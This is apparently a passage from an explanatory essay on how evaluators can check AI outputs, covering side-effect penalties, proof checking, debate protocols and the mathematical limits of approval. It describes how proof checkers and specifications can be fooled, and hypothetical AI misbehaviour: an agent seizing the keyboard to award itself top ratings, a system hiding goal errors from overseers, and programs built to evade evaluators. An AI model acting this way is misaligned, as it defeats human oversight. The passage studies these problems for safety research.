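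In the formal version, each future task is to reach some goal state. A task contributes γ^N to the extra reward, where N is the number of steps the system would need to reach the goal from its current state and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a goal ten steps away contributes about 0.90, and an unreachable goal contributes 0. The extra reward is proportional to the average of these contributions over all goal states. Returning to the starting state is only one of these goals, so breaking an egg makes a few goals unreachable, and burning down the kitchen makes many more unreachable.

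On its own, this reward gives the system a reason to interfere. In one test environment, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a diner. Eating the sushi would make every future task involving it impossible, so the system takes the sushi off the belt. A system that managed the water supply could likewise earn more reward by stopping residents from emptying a tank.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the system with an imaginary one that follows a *baseline policy*, such as doing nothing. If the imaginary system would need N′ steps to reach the goal, the task contributes γ^max(N, N′). If the imaginary system does nothing, the diner eats the sushi and N′ is infinite, so saving the sushi earns no reward. They prove that with this change the system never has an incentive to interfere, as long as the result of every action is certain.

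The comparison with doing nothing has to begin at the start of the task. Suppose the system opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the system closes the door. Some earlier methods compare each step with doing nothing from that moment on. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so these methods give the system no reason to close the door. If the comparison starts before the system opens the door, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the system has a reason to close the door after opening it.

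Krakovna and colleagues tested their method on small grids, where a system moves one square at a time. In two of the environments it had to collect coins without pushing boxes into places from which it couldn't recover them. The numbers below are average side effects per run:

| Extra reward | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| For reversibility | 2 | 3 |
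| For future tasks, calculated exactly | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| For future tasks, estimated by a neural network | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reward for reversibility made no difference, because a coin disappears when the system collects it. The exact method worked perfectly with two boxes but already required too much computation with three, so handling a whole city would require cruder estimates.

An evaluator who relies on this method has to trust somebody's choice of baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues leave open. "Doing nothing" could mean that the city keeps using the reservoir, or that it also stops maintaining the reservoir's dam. Anything that goes wrong under the baseline doesn't count as a side effect.

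The evaluator also has to trust the list of states, because the list determines the future tasks. If no state includes lead, no future task requires lead-free water, and the system loses no reward by contaminating the water with lead. Adding lead to the list doesn't determine how much weight it should get. The tests gave every goal state equal weight, so if a description contains a thousand facts about valves and one about lead, the reward depends mostly on valves.

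Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching off the fridge changes a property of every particle in the universe. The measured size of a side effect depends on which properties the model includes. No sensible person would include fridgeons in a model of a water supply, but the formula doesn't specify which properties to include.

### Protecting other people's plans

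In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Toryn Klassen and colleagues (2022) use explicit, STRIPS-like models in which several agents share an environment. They define a plan's negative side effects by how it affects the other agents, for example whether it stops one from reaching a goal that was possible before. They assign a penalty to each such loss and use existing software to search for a plan with the lowest total penalty.

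This avoids giving equal weight to every arrangement of valves. The city can list the fire brigade, which needs pressure in the hydrants, and the farmers downstream, who need the river, and ask for a plan that lets both do their work. The software can also show which of them a plan would harm, in steps the engineers can check.

The evaluator has to trust that the list of people and goals is complete. A patient who uses a dialysis machine at home depends on the chemistry of the tap water, and the city may not know the patient exists. The causal rules also have to be right, since a plan that ruins the farmers' soil through an effect missing from the model will get a side-effect score of zero. If the software has to guarantee the lowest possible score, the problem is as computationally hard as planning in general.

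### Learning from complaints

An AI system can also learn about side effects from the people who suffer them. In one method that Saisubramanian and colleagues survey, the system begins with no knowledge of its side effects. People report the bad ones and their severity, and the system learns a penalty from the reports. It then looks for the plan with the smallest penalty that stays within a set loss of performance on its main task. If the city allows costs to rise by 5 per cent, the system will choose the least harmful plan within that limit, even if a plan that costs 6 per cent more would do no harm. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore consider the method unsuitable for harms that threaten safety.

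In another method, the system treats every feature of the world as locked unless it knows that it may change that feature, and searches for a plan that changes only unlocked features. If no such plan exists, it asks a person which further features it may alter. The evaluator therefore doesn't have to list every forbidden effect in advance, but the system can lock only the features it represents.

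Saisubramanian and colleagues note that feedback is expensive and can be biased or late. The system may also describe the world too coarsely to learn from the feedback. Suppose two plans have identical flows and pressures, but people report illness under one of them. A system that distinguishes plans only by flow and pressure can't learn to prefer the other. People can sometimes change the environment instead. For example, a city could replace its lead pipes first, but somebody has to know that the pipes are the problem.

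An evaluator who relies on feedback has to trust that people will notice the harm and connect it with the plan in time to act. Residents will complain about brown water within a day. But lead in water has no colour or taste, and its effects on children may take years to appear and can have many other causes. A system that learns from complaints would learn to keep the water clear, but could still supply water containing lead.

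## Proofs and interactive checks that the maker can supply

The engineers can't ask for a proof that the water plan is harmless, because nobody can define harm precisely enough. But when an evaluator has a *specification*, a precise statement of what an output must and must not do, the maker may be able to prove that the output meets it. In *proof-carrying code*, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996, the maker delivers a program with a formal proof. The evaluator runs a proof checker instead of analysing the program. The checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

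### A program with its proof

Suppose a program finds the largest number in a list. It stores the first number, then replaces the stored number whenever it reads a bigger one. The specification requires the result to be in the list and to be at least as large as everything else in it. The maker supplies an *invariant*, a statement that stays true each time the program reads a number. Here the invariant is that the stored number is the largest so far. The checker then needs proofs of three things:

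1. The invariant is true after the program reads the first number.
2. If it is true before the program reads another number, it is still true afterwards.
3. When no numbers are left, it implies the specification.

These proofs cover lists of every length, which testing cannot do. They don't conflict with Rice's theorem, because the checker only has to verify a proof and can reject any program whose proof fails. The evaluator also has far less to trust, since the same checker works for thousands of programs.

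### Proofs for AI-written code

AI systems can now write many of these proofs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), language models received formal specifications and had to write programs that provably met them. They succeeded on 82.2 per cent of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find many proofs automatically, but on only 26.8 per cent in Lean, where the models had to write out more of the proof themselves. *AlgoVeri* (2026) tested models on the same 77 classical algorithms in both languages and reported success rates of 40.3 per cent in Dafny and 7.8 per cent in Lean.

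Newer results suggest that the proofs are no longer the main obstacle. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 500 real problems that users had reported in Python software. The table gives the share of the model's fixes that passed tests withheld from it, with ranges covering three verification systems, including Lean.

| What the model had besides the report | Fixes that passed |
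|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verification system and a specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% |
| The places in the code that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A verification system and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% |

With a correct specification, nearly all the fixes that passed the tests also had a valid proof. Passing the tests was weaker evidence that a fix was correct when there was no such specification. AI auditors examined the 425 passing fixes in the first row, and for 134 of them found a new test that the developers' own fix passed and the model's failed. Some of these differences may be harmless, because a report rarely says what should happen in every case.

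Writing their own specifications didn't help the models, and panels of AI auditors approved only 56 per cent of those specifications. Most of the rejected ones described some of the required behaviour correctly but left out the rest. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the auditors' verdicts are evidence rather than proof.

The proofs apply to a version of the code written in the verification system's language, not directly to the Python that people run. AI auditors judge whether the two versions match. The proofs also rely on assumptions about how existing functions behave, based on tests with random inputs. As with Thompson's compiler, the evaluator has to remember which version of the code the approval covers.

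### The wrong specification

One problem in *SWE-Proof* concerned a plotting program that cut off parts of a histogram. The specification requires every point to lie inside the plot's frame, and each side of the frame to touch a point. If the model had left out the second requirement, a program that always drew an enormous frame would have met the specification.

A verifier may even accept a program when the specification doesn't define what the program should output. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) used other researchers' published method to generate programs for simple coding tasks. On one set of tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs, but 94.7 per cent of those contained no statement of what the output should be, so Dafny had proved only such things as that the program would finish. Only 1.9 per cent contained a statement that referred to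 the separate specification. The result shows how little a verifier's acceptance can establish, but it isn't a fair measure of what the model could do, because the prompt's example contained no such statement.

Vempaty and colleagues also built a system that always ties the proof to the specification. On two sets of tasks, 11 and 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak. For example, one for finding the largest number in a list might require only that the output be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 meets that requirement, although the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

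Letting a model read the program before it writes the specification is also risky. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models faulty programs along with the requirements, and in a minority of cases the faulty program met the specification the model wrote. This happened more often because the model had described what the program did than because the specification was too weak. A proof that the program meets such a specification can be valid even though the program is wrong.

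### The checker and the computer

The software that runs a verified program can have flaws of its own. Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file under one gigabyte returns the original. This theorem would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) reports that another AI agent attacked the program with over 105 million test runs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

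They did reveal two flaws elsewhere. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, about which nobody had proved anything. It would try to reserve as much memory as a file's header specified, and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, which supports every Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24 bytes, but its arithmetic wrapped around to 0 at 2^64. A request for 2^64 − 1 bytes therefore reserved only 23, and the program could then write past the end of them.

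Proof checkers have flaws too. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes one in Lean's kernel, the core that checks proofs. The kernel didn't check that an instruction for reading part of a data structure matched the structure's type, which made it possible to prove that 0 = 1. In July 2026 somebody used the flaw to publish a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. A separately written checker also accepted it, so a second check of the kind Wheeler used for compilers didn't help. Lean's developers had a fix within days, but Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, predicted that "this is going to keep happening" because AI systems are good at finding such flaws.

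Evaluators can avoid some of these problems by limiting what a proof may rely on. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof that exploited a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text operation and its compiled code. The proof had to assume that the compiled code was correct, and Lean lists that assumption on request. But no extra assumptions were listed for the false proofs in Brossard's report.

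Triggering the kernel flaw takes carefully constructed expressions, so an author is very unlikely to do it by accident. A proof checker is therefore excellent protection against mistakes, but somewhat weaker against a maker who is trying to fool it.

Every proof also assumes that the hardware works. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions, and a program with a flawless proof could have given wrong results on it.

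### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports.

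The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised fourteen. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI said its own audit had found the problems. A company representative said about half the results had been released without full verification.

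A sign error is easy to confirm once someone points it out, as Christiano would expect, but finding one can mean reading hundreds of pages. OpenAI also selected these results from its attempts at about 4,000 problems. If 3,600 of those attempts failed and OpenAI's checks wrongly passed 1 per cent of the failures, about 36 of the published results would be wrong.

When a result has a Lean proof, mathematicians can leave the steps to the checker. They still have to read the definitions and the final statement to make sure the model proved the conjecture people care about and not an easier one with the same name. This is the specification problem again, but a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

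### Questioning a prover

All of these proofs are written documents. Unless NP equals coNP, some formulas are false under every setting of their variables but have no short written proof of this. In December 1989, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan showed that a *prover* can still convince a *verifier* that such a formula is always false, by answering a few random questions. Their method is called the *sum-check protocol*.

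Take the formula x and (not x or y) and not y. It requires x to be true and y to be false, but then the middle bracket is false, so no setting works. To turn the formula into arithmetic, write 1 for true and 0 for false, replace "not y" with 1 − y, and replace "and" with multiplication. The middle bracket is false only if x is true and y is false, so it becomes 1 − x(1 − y). The whole formula becomes

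g(x, y) = x × (1 − x(1 − y)) × (1 − y).

The function g equals 1 for any setting that makes the formula true and 0 for any other. The claim that no setting works therefore means that the four values g(0,0), g(0,1), g(1,0) and g(1,1) add up to 0.

The formula has no logical meaning when x is 5, but g(5, y) can still be calculated, and the protocol depends on this. To keep numbers small, both sides replace every result with its remainder after division by a prime, here 101. For example, −20 becomes 81.

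1. The prover adds up the two values of y but leaves x open. It sends the polynomial g(x,0) + g(x,1), which simplifies to x − x².
2. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for x and checks that the results add up to 0, as the prover claimed. It then picks a random number from 0 to 100 for x, say 5. The polynomial gives 5 − 25 = −20, or 81, so the prover now has to show that g(5,0) + g(5,1) is 81.
3. The prover sends g(5, y), which simplifies to −20 + 45y − 25y².
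4. The verifier puts in 0 and 1 for y and checks that the results add up to 81. It then picks a random number for y, say 3, for which the polynomial gives −110, or 92.
5. The verifier calculates g(5,3) directly from the formula. It gets 5 × 11 × (−2) = −110, which is also 92, and accepts the claim.

Now suppose the formula is just x and (not x or y), which is true only when x and y are both true. The four values add up to 1, but a dishonest prover claims they add up to 0. The correct first polynomial is 2x − x², and the verifier would reject it because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, not 0. So the prover has to send a different polynomial, such as x − x².

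Two different polynomials of degree at most 2 agree on at most two of the 101 possible values of x. If the verifier picks 5, the false polynomial gives 81 and the correct one gives 86. The prover now has to defend another false total, so it needs another false polynomial, which again agrees with the correct one on at most two values. If the verifier avoids those values in both rounds, its own calculation in the last step exposes the prover. The verifier's chance of being fooled is therefore at most 2/101 + 2/101, or about 4 per cent.

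With only two variables, the verifier could more easily have tried all four settings. With 100 variables and 300 brackets, there are 2^100 settings, but the protocol takes only 100 rounds. Each variable appears at most once in a bracket, so no variable is raised to a power above 300. If the prime is slightly larger than 2^100, the chance of fooling the verifier is at most 100 × 300 / 2^100, or about 2 in 10^26. The prime has to be that large because otherwise the number of working settings could be a nonzero multiple of it, which would equal 0 modulo the prime.

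The prover must not know the random numbers in advance. If it knew that the verifier would pick 5, it could send a false polynomial that matches the true one at 5.

### IP = PSPACE

*IP* is the class of questions whose yes-answers a prover can establish in this way. The verifier must run in polynomial time, and the prover may have unlimited computing power. If the answer is yes, some prover convinces the verifier with probability at least 2/3. If the answer is no, every prover fails with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the protocol makes errors as rare as needed.

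About two weeks after Lund and his colleagues announced their result, Adi Shamir extended the sum-check method to prove that IP = PSPACE, so an interactive proof exists for every question a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory. These questions include whether a ReLU network has no bad input and, if the engineers have a complete model, whether no sequence of valve operations could leave the hospital without water. They don't include the halting problem, or the question about simplified transformers with inputs of any length, which is provably outside PSPACE.

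The theorem makes the verifier's work easy, but not the prover's. With 100 variables, the obvious way to calculate the first polynomial is to add up 2^99 terms for each value of x, which takes about 2 × 10^13 years at a billion terms a second. A shortcut that worked for every formula would also give an efficient way to decide whether a formula can come out true, because anyone could run the prover and the verifier together and see whether the verifier accepted the claim. The proof that Snoogle trained its classifier as agreed is more practical, because it only covers a calculation that Snoogle was able to carry out.

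The claim also has to be formal. In the last step the verifier calculates the formula's value at x = 5 and y = 3, so it needs the formula. If the question is whether a paper is convincing, the evaluator can ask people for a yes or no answer, but has no formula for their judgement. For this reason, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE can be adapted to human judgement.

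### Debate

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to provide some of the same benefit for informal claims. Two AI systems argue about whether an output is correct, and a person judges who won. Each debater breaks its argument into smaller claims, and its opponent picks one to challenge. This continues until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle.

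*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The reviewing system reports that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the calculation step by step. The reviewer objects to a step that calls a library, the coder quotes the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the documentation is for a different version. The judge only has to look up which version is installed.

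Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who works in polynomial time can use their debate to settle any question in PSPACE. With that power, the honest debater can always identify which claim to challenge. Real AI systems have limited computing power, and may detect that an argument is wrong without being able to locate the error.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

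Beth Barnes described this in 2020 as the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which had come up in experiments with debate. For example, suppose a debater, Alice, says that Cook's product of two 1000-digit primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Her opponent, Bob, knows that she is wrong, because quick tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors.

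To win, Bob has to choose the range that contains a factor, then the right tenth of that range, and so on for about a thousand rounds. If he chooses wrongly, Alice's remaining claim is true and the judge sides with her. Bob would have to factor the number to be sure of winning. If he guesses, his chance is about 1 in 10^1000. Alice doesn't need to know the factors either. In this example the judge could run a quick test too, but most informal arguments have no such test.

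Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem in 2024 by requiring debaters to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. This gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read most of the argument.

In the 2025 protocol, Bob estimates the probability of each smaller claim instead of choosing one to attack. Alice then has to find a wrong estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. For the ten ranges, Bob can say that each has a 10 per cent chance of containing a factor. Alice can't factor the number, so she can't improve much on these estimates, and her argument gains her almost nothing.

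Bob can defeat some correct arguments in the same way, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be *stable*. An argument is stable if small changes in the probabilities of its smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. The first version of their preprint defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of them later found and corrected the mistake. Even the corrected theorem protects against dishonest arguments only on average over many questions.

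### Rejecting sensitive arguments

Li and colleagues have a newer protocol for the same kinds of problem, and its guarantee holds for each question. Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and says which are true. Both sides have agreed in advance how her answers determine the conclusion. If Bob can show that the conclusion is too sensitive to a few errors, Alice loses. Otherwise, he picks one of the smaller claims at random, and the debate continues with that one.

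Suppose Alice's conclusion depends on 99 published papers. If she is wrong about the conclusion, she must be wrong about enough papers to change it.

| Alice's argument | Papers she must be wrong about | Bob's chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| 66 papers support the conclusion, and a majority is enough | At least 17 | At least 26% |
| 50 papers support it, and a majority is enough | At least 1 | At least 2% |
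| All 99 papers have to support it, and all do | At least 1 | At least 1% |

Bob has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to choose at random among the claims that matter, but he doesn't have to know which papers are flawed. Li and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity with a number ρ, called its *fractional block sensitivity*. We give each smaller claim a weight, so that every set of errors that would change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest possible sum of all the weights. In the first row, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If errors have changed the conclusion and Bob picks claims in proportion to their weights, he finds an error with probability at least 1/ρ.

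If the debate has d levels and ρ never exceeds the agreed limit, a false claim loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With a limit of 4 and five levels, that probability is at least 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would expose a false claim with 95 per cent probability. The judge answers one simple question in each debate. If every claim depends on 99 others, checking the whole argument would take 99^5 answers, or about 9.5 billion.

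Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgement only by asking questions can do much better. If ρ is 99 at every level, as in the last row of the table, the number of questions is again on the order of 99^5.

This is a problem for absence claims such as "none of these ranges contains a factor", which require every part to be true, so a single error can change the conclusion. The protocol would reject Alice's argument about Cook's number, but it would also reject the same argument about a number that really is prime. An ordinary mathematical proof also fails if one necessary step fails, as happened with the sign error in OpenAI's manuscript. Alice can win only if she finds an argument for the same conclusion that is less sensitive to single errors, and there may not be one.

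The guarantee also assumes that an honest Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly, and that the judge is always right about the final question. Suppose the judge is wrong once in 1,000 answers, and these errors are random. In 3,000 debates, an honest Alice would lose about three times. A dishonest Alice might lose only about six times, so it would take many more debates to tell them apart. If the judge always makes the same mistake about the same question, more debates don't help, and Alice can choose arguments that lead to that question.

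### Debating whether an AI system is safe

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-wrote, argues that human judges do make consistent mistakes about some very important questions. The paper considers a plan in which AI systems do the research needed to decide whether the next, more capable system is safe to release. The argument applies even if none of these systems is trying to deceive people.

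Developers can't safely put a dangerous system in charge of something important and see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge how well it applies to the new system. In most sciences, researchers eventually discover such misjudgements because later experiments fail. Here, developers might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

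AI systems can also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model and could make the results worthless. A reviewer used to human researchers' mistakes might check the statistics carefully and ignore the file name.

The paper's other main concern is that a safety assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is correct. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being misleading. If these chances are independent, all ten are misleading in one case in ten billion. If the studies all share an assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, all ten are misleading in one case in ten. OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts were a small example of shared error, since two of them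 depended on a construction in the third.

Existing debate protocols don't handle this well. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the two sides must agree in advance on a rule that gives the right conclusion whenever the smaller answers are right. A majority vote doesn't meet this requirement if the studies share an assumption, because each study's reported results can be accurate while the majority is wrong about safety. Bob could attack the assumption, but the judge would then have to decide how likely the assumption is to be true, and the whole research field may share the mistake.

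The paper suggests testing oversight methods on problems where experts know the answer and the judges don't. Researchers could also have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers, then see which errors AI-assisted reviewers miss. These tests would measure how often the methods catch errors that somebody can identify, but they couldn't measure how often the methods catch errors that the experts also miss.

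## Whether approval of these outputs is well defined

If an evaluator can easily check the property that matters, we don't need to define approval very carefully, because any competent evaluator will reach the same verdict. For outputs that nobody can fully check, different definitions give different verdicts. Take the program that deletes the user's files if it ever finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. "The evaluator approves this program" could mean any of four things:

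- The actual verdict: a reviewer studies the program for an hour, then accepts or rejects it.
- The verdict in the limit: a reviewer goes on checking forever and may revise the verdict. The one that counts is the one they eventually stop revising.
- The fully informed verdict: an imaginary reviewer knows whether the conjecture is true, and approves the program if it will never delete anything.
- The three-way verdict: a reviewer who can't tell may answer "no verdict".

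A hurried reviewer who only runs the program will approve it. Most mathematicians believe the conjecture is true, and if it is, the fully informed reviewer will also approve the program. A cautious reviewer will return no verdict.

Approval is *well defined* if its definition gives exactly one verdict for each output. A rule that approves everything is well defined but not useful. We also want someone to be able to determine the verdict, and we want the verdict to be right about the property it is supposed to track. No definition with only two verdicts can meet all three requirements for every program.

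### Approval-directed agents

In December 2014, Christiano proposed defining good behaviour for an AI system as behaviour its overseer would approve of. In his example, a person called Hugh oversees an AI system called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano calls this an *approval-directed agent*. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action it expects to have the best results, whether or not Hugh could see why.

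In chess, a goal-directed AI, Arthur, plays the moves most likely to win, while an approval-directed Arthur plays the moves that his human overseer, Hugh, would consider good. The approval-directed Arthur can therefore play no better than the weaker of the two. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects mistakes to do less harm than they would in a goal-directed system. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will do careless work, and Hugh will probably notice. By contrast, a system with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error from people who would correct it.

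Hugh doesn't think about every action at length, so Arthur has to predict what he would say if he did. Christiano worried that thinking for a very long time could change what Hugh cares about, or convince him that he lives in a simulation. He preferred something like Hugh's opinion after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. In this proposal, approval therefore means the verdict Hugh would reach in a fixed amount of time, which is hypothetical and longer than the time he really takes.

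Using an imaginary Hugh helps to make the rating well defined. In another version of the proposal, Arthur learns from ratings that Hugh types in, and predicts the rating that somebody will later enter for each action. Suppose one possible action is to seize the keyboard. If Arthur expects Hugh to rate this action, it predicts a low rating and leaves the keyboard alone. If it expects to enter the top rating itself after seizing the keyboard, it predicts a high rating, seizes the keyboard and enters that rating. Nothing that happens contradicts either prediction, so the definition doesn't determine the rating. This can't happen with an imaginary Hugh, because nothing Arthur does can affect him. Christiano wrote that he wouldn't want to use the learning version where the stakes are high.

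The imaginary Hugh can still be wrong. If a program has a flaw that takes a week to find, he will approve it after a few hours, and an Arthur that searches through enough programs will find one like this. Christiano's remedy is to make Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur then won't look for Hugh's blind spots, because Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for them. But not every internal decision can be made this way, since working out what Hugh would approve also takes internal steps. Christiano also wants Hugh to become more capable as Arthur does, with help from earlier AI systems. This still requires solving the informed oversight problem.

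### A program that does the opposite

An actual verdict always exists if the evaluator has a deadline and treats silence as rejection, but that verdict may not match whether the output has the property. Gumbau Mezquita describes three limits of practical checks: they cover finitely many tests, they stop after a limited time, and they can detect only what their terms can describe. The first two limits apply to running the Goldbach program for an hour, and the third applies to the water model that left out the coating on the pipes.

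The preprint argues that any such check, unless it arbitrarily rejects correct evidence, will approve some self-modifying system at every stage even though that system persistently violates the property. Like the preprint's other results, this shows that such a system exists, but not that developers are likely to encounter one.

A better method or a longer deadline can't remove the problem completely. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of their preprint, explain this with a *diagonal argument*, which constructs a case that contradicts whatever the evaluator decides. Suppose E is a program that judges whether other programs will ever delete files. We can write a program D that contains a copy of E and does the following:

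1. Run E on D's own text.
2. If E approves, delete the user's files. If E rejects, stop without deleting anything.

If E approves D, D deletes the files, so E should have rejected it. If E rejects D, D is harmless, so E should have approved it. If E never answers, D waits forever and deletes nothing, so E gives no verdict on a harmless program. Therefore, for every computable evaluator, there is some program on which it gives the wrong verdict or none.

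D can examine its own text because a running program can copy its code from the computer's memory. Melo and colleagues compare E to a librarian's catalogue that lists whether each book will ever have a sequel. In their analogy, one author looks up the entry for their own book and does the opposite.

An evaluator can avoid mistakes by returning "no verdict", but it will then fail to approve some harmless programs. Suppose E never approves a harmful program, and we change D so that it deletes the files only if E approves it. E can't approve D, because D would then be harmful, so D never deletes anything. Anyone who knows that E never approves a harmful program can work out that D is harmless. But if E approved D for this reason, D would delete the files, and the reason would be false.

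A second evaluator could approve D, but we could then write a program that does the same thing to the second evaluator. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar argument about AI systems that supervise each other, and correctly concludes that adding supervisors never removes the limit. Adding an evaluator can still be useful, because it may settle some programs that the others couldn't.

Refusing to approve D loses little, since D would delete the user's files if E approved it. E also has some simple protections. For example, if E takes an hour to run and rejects any program that takes more than a minute, D will run out of time before it can compute E's verdict on it. Human evaluators have a different protection, because no existing program can calculate exactly what a particular person will say. But an approval-directed agent has to predict Hugh's verdicts, and the better its predictions are, the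 closer it comes to having the exact calculation that D needs.

### Verdicts in the limit

Suppose the evaluator has no deadline and can revise its verdict. E. Mark Gold and the philosopher Hilary Putnam both wrote about procedures of this kind in the same 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) allowed a procedure to change its answer any finite number of times, as long as its last answer is correct, even if nobody can tell which answer is the last.

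*On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) gives a modern version of the definition. Let f(x, t) be the verdict on output x at time t, with 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. The procedure f decides a property in the limit if f(x, t) eventually stays at 1 when x has the property and eventually stays at 0 when it doesn't.

For a refutable claim, such as "this program never deletes files", the evaluator can approve the program at once and then search for an input that makes it delete a file. If the evaluator finds one, it switches to rejection and never switches back. This rule, "approve until refuted", reaches the right verdict for every program after at most one change. However, as Putnam put it, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". If the program never deletes files, the evaluator never finds out that its approval is final.

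Mathematicians can sometimes work out a deadline, a number of steps after which the evaluator can be sure that a machine still running will never halt. For five-state machines, the Busy Beaver result sets the deadline at 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knows the deadline for six states, and no algorithm can calculate one for every number of states, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

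Some claims require more changes of mind. One example is the claim that the invoice program, run on a particular list, will print a total and never delete a file. The evaluator starts by rejecting the program, approves it when the total appears, and rejects it for good if it deletes something, which makes at most two changes. Putnam proved that a fixed limit on the number of changes is enough for exactly those claims that we can build, using "and", "or" and "not", from claims that a search would eventually confirm if true.

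He also worked out what a procedure can decide if it may change its mind any finite number of times. It must be possible to write the claim in both of these forms, where a computer can check R and S for any particular a and b:

- There is an a such that R(a, b) is true for every b.
- For every a, there is a b such that S(a, b) is true.

The claim "this program halts on every input" fits the second form, because it means that for every input there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped. Dartmouth's *Chapter 7 Supplemental Notes* (2011), from a course on computability, list this claim as *complete* for the second form, which means that every other claim of that form can be translated into it. If it also fit the first form, every claim of the second form would too, and logicians have proved that some don't, so it doesn't fit the first form.

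A version of the diagonal argument shows directly why no evaluator can settle this claim correctly for every program, even with unlimited time. Let E be any procedure that keeps issuing verdicts on whether a program halts on every input. We write a program P that takes a whole number n, works through E's verdicts on P itself at times n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and halts when it reaches a rejection. There are three possibilities:

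- E eventually settles on approval. If n is large enough, P never finds a rejection and runs forever, so approval is wrong.
- E eventually settles on rejection. P then finds a rejection whatever n is, so it halts on every input, and rejection is wrong.
- E never settles, so it has no verdict in the limit.

Schubert (1974) studied procedures that take a limit of limits, and compared them to an ever-growing community of inquirers. Suppose inquirer k watches the program run on every input from 0 to k, and answers "no" until it has halted on all of them, then "yes". Each inquirer changes their answer at most once and ends up right about their own inputs. If the program halts on every input, every inquirer eventually answers "yes". If it runs forever on input 7, every inquirer from number 7 onwards answers "no" forever.

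The community's final answers therefore determine the right verdict, but no algorithm can compute that verdict from them, even in the limit. At any moment, only finitely many inquirers can have switched to "yes", so nearly all are still answering "no" even if the program always halts.

### An evaluator who knows all the facts

Defining approval as the verdict of a fully informed evaluator makes that verdict right by definition, but doesn't help anyone find it. If the property being judged is precise, we might as well leave out the evaluator and ask whether the output has the property. The definition is more useful as a test of whether there is a right verdict.

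The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* describes Turing's 1939 method for studying such evaluators mathematically. He imagined a machine with an *oracle* that answers any question of a certain type in a single step, even if no ordinary program could answer it. An evaluator with an oracle for the halting problem can judge, for any ordinary program, whether it will ever delete files. The evaluator writes a second program that searches all of the first program's inputs for one that causes a deletion and halts if it finds one, then asks the oracle whether this search will halt.

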